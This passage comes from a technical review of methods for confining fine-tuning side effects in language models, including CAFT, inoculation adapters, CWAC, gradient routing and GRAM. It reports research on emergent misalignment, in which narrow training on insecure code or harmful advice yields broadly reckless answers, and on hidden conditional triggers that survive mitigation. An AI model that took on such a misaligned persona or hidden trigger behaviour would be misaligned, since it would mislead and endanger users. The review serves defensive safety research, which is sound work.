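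In a companion experiment closer to a scoped update, Nadaf stopped the trained matrices from changing along the subspace, rather than removing it from the activations. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Evidently, an update that does not write along a harmful direction can still cause activity there, because later layers can turn other changes into that activity. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of restricting weights rather than activations. Nadaf also found that subspaces taken from activations correspond poorly to the directions in which fine-tuning changes the weights. A restriction built from the weight changes of already misaligned models did slightly better, lowering the rate from 22.6% to 20.9%.

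Drake and Eberstadt found that a smaller update can affect unrelated behaviour more than a larger one. When they trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned after low-rank LoRA, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. They attribute the difference to the adapter's limited capacity. Strengthening an existing persona makes flawed code more probable and requires less capacity than learning the flawed code itself, which full fine-tuning has enough capacity to do. Consistent with this, LoRA moved the model's activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away.

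Full fine-tuning did not have this advantage on openly harmful data. It gave a misalignment rate of about 22% when the training data was bad medical advice. The two methods also used different learning rates, and all the models came from one family. Still, the insecure-code result is a reason not to assume that training fewer parameters limits the side effects better.

Misalignment learned from different subjects may also depend on some of the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on different kinds of harmful advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the residual stream towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the outputs of the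 same heads in the original model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Subject of the harmful advice | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Five heads therefore account for much of the effect, at least for finance and sports, though the test used only nine questions. The shared ranking may also be partly due to the method, because all three directions came from the same set of answers, which the medical copy generated.

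A narrow update affects some answers more than others, and these differences may be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. This is consistent with an adapter that responds to far more inputs than the developer intended.

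### Removing an unwanted concept during training

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) reverses the usual approach to confinement. The developer leaves the weights free to change but prevents the model from using certain concepts while it learns. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. It has four steps:

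1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations. One way is to fine-tune the model normally, then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions in which its activations changed. Another is to use an SAE.
2. Look at the text that activates each direction most strongly, and pick out the directions that stand for unwanted concepts.
3. Fine-tune the original model while removing those directions from its activations.
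4. Use the finished model normally, with nothing removed.

If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions, step 3 replaces each activation h with

h′ = (I − VVᵀ)h

The same projection applies to the gradients. Strengthening the unwanted concept can no longer improve the model's performance on the training data, so training has to improve it some other way.

The researchers tested CAFT on three tasks, starting with insecure code. Some of the directions they removed responded to text about crime, violence or secrecy. With PCA, misalignment fell by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B. The abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 gives a factor of 10 and reports no loss of performance on the training task. The gap between the two figures matters little in practice. From a starting rate of 4.7%, a factor of 18 would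 leave 0.26% and a factor of 10 would leave 0.47%, a difference of about two answers in a thousand.

CAFT reduced misalignment by more than weaker learning alone would explain. Models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote equally insecure code. Directions chosen by a person also worked better than random directions or the top directions from an automatic ranking.

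The other two tasks contained a misleading pattern in every training example. In one, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, but the grammatical answer always matched gender stereotypes about professions. In the other, it saw two multiple-choice questions at once and had to learn which to ignore. The researchers tested the models on examples where the misleading pattern gave the wrong answer. In some cases CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. It failed when the model had to tell a question about subject–verb agreement from one about pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate directions for these closely related concepts.

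The method therefore depends on someone recognising the unwanted concept in a list of activating passages. Language models can do some of this work, but kh4dien and colleagues found them less reliable than people. The method also doesn't specify what the model should learn instead, so the model could learn a different bad generalisation that nobody anticipated.

Removing a concept can also remove the behaviour that the developer wanted to teach. In Nadaf's experiment, the model that lost all its misalignment also stopped giving the narrow bad advice (its score for that behaviour fell from 90.2% to 0%). Insecure code is apparently easier to separate from a reckless persona than reckless advice is. Nadaf's measures of misalignment and narrow bad advice came from the same alignment ratings, so a general rise in those ratings would lower both.

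A seemingly similar operation can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a persona direction from a model's activations while the model learned bad medical advice. This pushed the model away from the persona instead of deleting the direction, and misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. A plausible reason is that training shifted the model toward the persona to offset the subtraction, and this shift remained once the subtraction stopped.

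### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

A model might also not learn an unwanted trait during training if something else already produces it. Inoculation prompting uses this idea. The developer adds a prompt requesting the bad behaviour during training and omits it afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt found that this lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0% in their insecure-code experiment. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculation prompting and two other common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

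Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter. They first train the adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone and freeze it. They then attach it while a second adapter learns the real task:

during training: W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

after training: W = W₀ + B₂A₂

B₁A₁ is the frozen inoculation adapter and B₂A₂ is the task adapter. Because the first already makes the unwanted parts of the training data more probable, the second can fit the data while learning less of them.

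In one test, the training data were harmful recommendations about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. The inoculation adapter learned misalignment from altered answers to general chat questions, so its training data included nothing about sports. The adapter reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model learned to use French about equally well with either method.

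Riché and colleagues ran nine tests of this kind, with different models and pairs of traits. On average, the basic inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but weakened the wanted one more than inoculation prompting did. Two versions with trainable gates, which control the adapter's strength on each token, preserved more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one. The confidence intervals were wide, and the researchers had chosen three of the nine tests because inoculation prompting was likely to fail on them.

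The adapter's content seems to matter. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size had almost no effect. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped somewhat, but much less than one trained on the right trait.

Adapters can also inoculate a model against behaviour that a prompt cannot produce. In one test, every training example was French text in a cipher that the model did not know. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher, while inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher. In three tests, the researchers found no new hidden triggers after using the basic adapter. Inoculation prompting left several, including prompts that told the model not to behave badly. The gated adapters left some weaker triggers, mostly in the version that best preserved the wanted trait.

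### Holding safety behaviour in place

Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC) protects a behaviour that the model already has, its refusal of harmful requests. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken this. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, begin with harmful prompts that the original model refuses. They record the inputs X that reach one MLP matrix in each layer, then look for read directions that these inputs hardly use. A projection Π keeps every update within those directions, so that

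ΔWΠX ≈ 0

The update then has almost no direct effect on how the matrix handles the recorded prompts. This resembles the way ROME turns its read side away from common inputs, applied here to harmful requests. The second constraint is a penalty on drift in SAE features linked to refusal:

L = L_task + λ × (average squared drift on harmful prompts)

Peng and colleagues argue that neither constraint is enough alone, because activations can drift even when the weights barely change. But for a fixed prompt, activations can change only if some weights earlier in the model have changed. So the argument shows only that protecting one matrix cannot guarantee safety while others are free to change, not that weight constraints fail in general. In the experiments, each constraint helped on its own, and using both worked best.

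The researchers fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on sentiment, news topics and mathematics. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. Both columns give averages over the three tasks, with ordinary fine-tuning first and CWAC second.

| Model | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 → 10.8 | 85.0 → 85.1 |
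| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 → 9.8 | 87.2 → 87.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 → 24.2 | 85.8 → 85.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 → 10.1 | 90.7 → 91.6 |

These improvements are large and barely reduce performance on the new tasks. However, they concern explicit harmful requests, while emergent misalignment appears in answers to harmless questions. Tests with harmful requests can miss it. Rao and colleagues also tried a standard set of such requests on their misaligned models and saw no strong sign of misalignment. A model protected by CWAC might therefore refuse harmful requests but still give reckless answers to ordinary ones.

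### What a developer must know in advance

The three methods need different knowledge before the protected training run begins, and this affects which surprises they can prevent.

| Method | What the developer needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CAFT | Directions that a person or model can recognise as unwanted | Concepts that nobody recognises or that have no separate direction |
| Inoculation adapters | A known unwanted trait and training examples of it | Traits absent from those examples |
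| CWAC | Harmful prompts that the model already refuses, and an SAE with features for refusal | Bad conduct in answers to harmless questions |

CAFT requires the least foresight about how the model will behave. A developer who had never heard of emergent misalignment could fine-tune a model on insecure code, notice that directions for crime and violence had become more active, and remove them in a second run. Inoculation adapters would not have helped, because the developer would have had no reason to collect examples of general misalignment. Once the trait is known, the adapters are easier to prepare than CAFT, because the examples can come from any subject and nobody has to interpret the model's activations.

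Riché and colleagues compared CAFT directly with inoculation adapters. On average, CAFT gave a worse balance between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. They knew the unwanted trait beforehand in all nine tests, so the comparison did not measure CAFT's ability to reveal one.

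## Can a model be trained so that its concepts are separable from the start?

Fine-tuning has to work with concepts as pretraining arranged them, and superposition makes them hard to separate. Even REdit, which separates circuits before an edit, starts from a pretrained model. A developer who controls pretraining can instead choose a place for a concept in advance and train the model to learn it there. Researchers have tried this with sets of weights for broad subjects such as virology and, on a much smaller scale, with single directions.

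### Gradient routing

The idea comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. The developer sets some weights aside for a concept and labels some of the training text that concerns it. A training step on labelled text then works like this:

1. The whole model predicts the next tokens, using the designated weights and all the others.
2. The loss measures how far the predictions were from the real text.
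3. The gradient passes backwards through the model. In the chosen layers, a mask lets it through the designated part and blocks it elsewhere.
4. The optimiser changes only the weights that still receive a gradient.

Unlabelled text goes through the same steps without a mask. A scoped update, by contrast, applies the same mask to every training example.

The mask acts on activations. If a is a layer's activation and m is the mask, the layer passes on

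a′ = m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a)

The stop operation keeps the value of a but makes training treat it as a constant. With a = (3, 5) and m = (1, 0), the next layer still receives (3, 5), but the gradient can flow back only through the 3. The mask therefore changes how training updates the weights without changing the prediction.

In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model from scratch and reserved a single coordinate of the residual stream for the word "California". Wherever "California" was the next word, they blocked the gradient through every other coordinate in layers 6 to 18. After training, adding a number to the reserved coordinate steered the model towards writing about California. The words most closely aligned with the coordinate also included Oregon, Colorado and Texas, although the researchers had not routed those words there. A region chosen in advance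 can apparently take in related concepts too, so fine-tuning along this coordinate might also change what the model writes about Oregon.

### Why missing labels do less harm

A developer who can label virology text could filter it out of the training data, but labels are rarely complete, and the model learns from every virology text that the filter misses. Gradient routing is less sensitive to missing labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the designated part has learned from labelled virology text, it also helps to predict unlabelled virology text, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from.

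Suppose the correct output for a text is 1, and the designated part already produces 0.8. The other weights then have only the remaining 0.2 to learn. With filtering, there is no designated part, so the other weights can learn the whole output from texts that the filter missed. An older design called DEMix also lacks this protection, because it sends each text through only one subject's module. If a virology text has no label, the virology module is not used to predict it.

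Cloud and colleagues compared these methods in a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with stories about forests as the target. When only some of the forest stories had labels, deleting the designated neurons removed more of the subject than filtering out the labelled stories did. Performance on other stories fell, and it fell further when the researchers routed more of the data.

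The largest test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Brief fine-tuning on web text repaired most of the damage there. After the researchers also retrained the model on two virology texts, its loss was still 0.182 above the original level on virology and 0.032 above it on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the virology test reduced the virology gap only slightly, to 0.171, so the neurons had absorbed more than those words.

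### Selective gradient masking

A mask on activations leaves a gap. An MLP has two matrices with neurons between them, and blocking the gradient at a neuron protects only the weights that feed into it. Labelled text can still change the weights in the second matrix. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, closed this gap by computing every gradient normally and then setting the gradients of all non-designated weights to zero. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

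| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Designated weights only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the designated weights | All except the designated weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on text in the second row teaches the model to manage without the designated weights, so that deleting them later does less damage.

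Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the designated weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. They call this ratio leakage, but it measures how much of the target reaches other weights, not how an update affects other concepts. The ratio fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are very small.

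They also looked at gradients with the masks switched off. Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the designated weights than English text did, as absorption predicts. In the other weights, the two languages produced gradients of similar size. The direction of those gradients may explain why the other weights still learned so little Spanish.

#### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

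Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test, trying to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. The table shows how much of the original training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss, so a low figure for biology means it was removed thoroughly.

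| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Filtering out biology | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 4% | 33% | 115% |

Filtering raised general performance above 100% because the researchers used the saved compute to train on more general text. Selective gradient masking lowered general performance by about 5% (the paper also gives 6%).

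The loss on related subjects was much larger. Some loss is unavoidable, because knowing biology helps a model predict medical text. Filtering out biology articles alone caused a 7% loss, compared with 38% for selective gradient masking. Masking probably also kept biology that appears inside medical articles out of the remaining weights, but the experiment can't separate this effect from accidental damage to the model's knowledge of medicine.

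The removal held up well when the researchers retrained all the weights on a mixture containing biology. The model needed 350 steps to reach the ordinary model's biology loss, the same as after the stricter filtering. A model treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's representations of a subject, needed only 50. Filtered models that started with the same general loss were not clearly more resistant to retraining, so the slower recovery was not simply a sign of a weaker model.

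Strict masking had another drawback, which matters more to someone who wants to use the designated part than to someone who plans to delete it. Before removal, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. In a looser version, biology text could also change the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the second MLP matrices. This version reached 70% before removal, but kept 12% afterwards, compared with 1% under strict masking. It also had four times as many designated neurons, which may explain part of the gain. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* points out that a designated part that is too small will force the model to store some of the knowledge elsewhere.

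### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a version with several removable parts. The researchers work mainly at AE Studio and Anthropic, and call the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer has its usual MLP, the core, and a smaller MLP for each subject that a developer may want to restrict. The layer's MLP output is

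h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h_in)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible configurations.

When the model trains on virology text, the general-purpose weights and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, and training always changes the module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general-purpose weights as frozen during this step, but in the paper's main experiment on real subjects, training also changed them on half of these batches. This fraction can be adjusted. In a small model trained on children's stories, never updating the general-purpose weights on such batches gave 88% on the topics to be kept and 69% on those to be removed, using a compute measure similar to the one for Wikipedia. Always updating them gave 104% and 89%. Updating these weights improves performance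 on a module's subject while the module is on, but it also helps the model retain that subject after the module is removed.

The next table gives the main results for this model, which has 26 million parameters and four removable topics. The last column shows the results on the removed topics after a short attempt to retrain the model on them.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | After retraining |
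|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94% | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| Separate filtered models | 96% | 96% | 78% | 87% |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 84% | 93% | 69% | 77% |
| MaxEnt (unlearning after training) | 96% | 93% | 84% | 98% |

A score of 77% is consistent with successful removal, because a model that has never seen the topic scores 78%. Children's stories share most of their language whatever their topic, so there is little topic-specific knowledge to remove.

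To test GRAM on real subjects, Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM roughly matched separately filtered models on general text, on the subjects that were kept and on those that were removed, with a fifth of the training compute. Retraining on about half a million tokens per subject reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, but GRAM resisted it about as well as the filtered models did. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or compute would recover some of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

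GRAM's advantage over filtering appeared when half the training text had no labels. In a 400-million-parameter model, GRAM scored 60% on the removed subjects, where lower is better, and filtering scored 85%. GRAM's general score was 96%, compared with 99% for filtering. The researchers tested the model only with every module off, so this experiment doesn't show how well the modules had learned their subjects.

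GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and performance on the removed subjects fell further behind in larger models. The two largest sizes had only one run each. All these results measure text prediction, not task performance, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models.

### Anchoring a concept to a direction

A developer can also choose a direction for a concept instead of a set of weights. Fraser and Wielopolski (2026), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, do this with an extra term in the training loss. If h is an activation and u is the chosen direction, both of length one, the term for each labelled example is

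1 − h·u

One loss term is zero when the activation points exactly along the direction u. A separate term keeps the activations for different inputs from crowding together. For each anchored concept, fewer than 0.1% of the examples need a label. Once a concept's direction is known, a developer can suppress the concept temporarily or delete the weights that serve it.

Fraser and Wielopolski tested this on a toy autoencoder, a network that compresses colours and then reconstructs them, with red as one of the anchored concepts. Colour is an unusually easy case because its true geometry is known exactly. A later experiment anchored red in a small transformer that had learned to complete colour-mixing equations. The anchoring term alone pulled other colours towards red's direction, so training needed a second term to push them away. The anchored model's accuracy was within 0.02 of the ordinary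 model's, but the experiment did not test whether removing red would leave the other colours intact.

### Choosing concepts before training

All these methods require the developer to know before pretraining which concepts will matter. Nobody could have reserved a module for emergent misalignment, for example, before researchers discovered it. Absorption reduces the number of labels the developer needs, but they still have to name the concept and find examples.

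*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to make this choice later, in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs (experts), and a router picks a few for each token. Text on a hazardous subject trains only a removable set of experts. General text trains only the original experts, which is meant to make the hazardous knowledge already in them fade. Attention and the other shared weights stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would presumably remain.

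The number of concepts is also small. Roland and colleagues went up to 20 story topics in one model. General performance stayed at about 88%, but scores on removed topics rose modestly as the number of topics grew. Reserving a separate place for every direction in an SAE would leave the model little room for superposition. The subjects in these experiments are broad, and a module for virology is more plausible than one for a single person such as Pierre Curie.

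### Fine-tuning inside a module

These experiments mostly test deletion, so they provide less evidence about whether a separable module is a good place for a scoped update. Deleting a virology module works if the remaining weights hold little virology. Training the module further could also affect the model's behaviour on other subjects, because an active GRAM module processes every token, whatever the subject, and its output enters the same residual stream as everything else.

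In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments on children's stories, turning on a module interfered with general stories when those stories had never passed through the modules during training. The model scored 98% on them with every module off, but only 87% with one on. Passing some general stories through randomly chosen modules during training brought both scores to about 93%. This adapted the rest of the model to the modules' outputs, but fine-tuning a module could change those outputs enough to bring the interference back.

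If a developer fine-tunes only the virology module, anyone using the model with that module switched off gets exactly the same model as before. A detachable LoRA adapter gives the same guarantee and doesn't require special pretraining.

Cloud et al., Shilov et al. and Roland et al. report no test in which they later fine-tuned only the designated part and measured the effect on other abilities. They fine-tuned their finished models to repair general damage or to see whether removed knowledge would return.

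The closest experiment compares GRAM with LoRA. Roland and colleagues trained a model without the four restricted subjects, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA adapter on each subject, using a mixture of general and specialised text. At 800 million parameters, this performed as well as GRAM on general text, on the subjects that were kept and on those that were removed. Confined fine-tuning can therefore add a subject with little damage to general performance, at least when the training includes general text. But turning on several adapters together usually made the model worse, while GRAM's modules combined without this problem, and the researchers do not yet know why.

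A separate region may not be necessary if the only aim is to prevent access to certain knowledge. *DETER* (2026) tests periodic updates during pretraining that suppress the target knowledge throughout the shared weights. Because this approach doesn't set aside a module for that knowledge, there is none to remove or fine-tune later.

Ordinary post-training may also weaken the separation before a developer can use it. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can change weights throughout a model, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether they would strengthen or erode the boundaries between modules.
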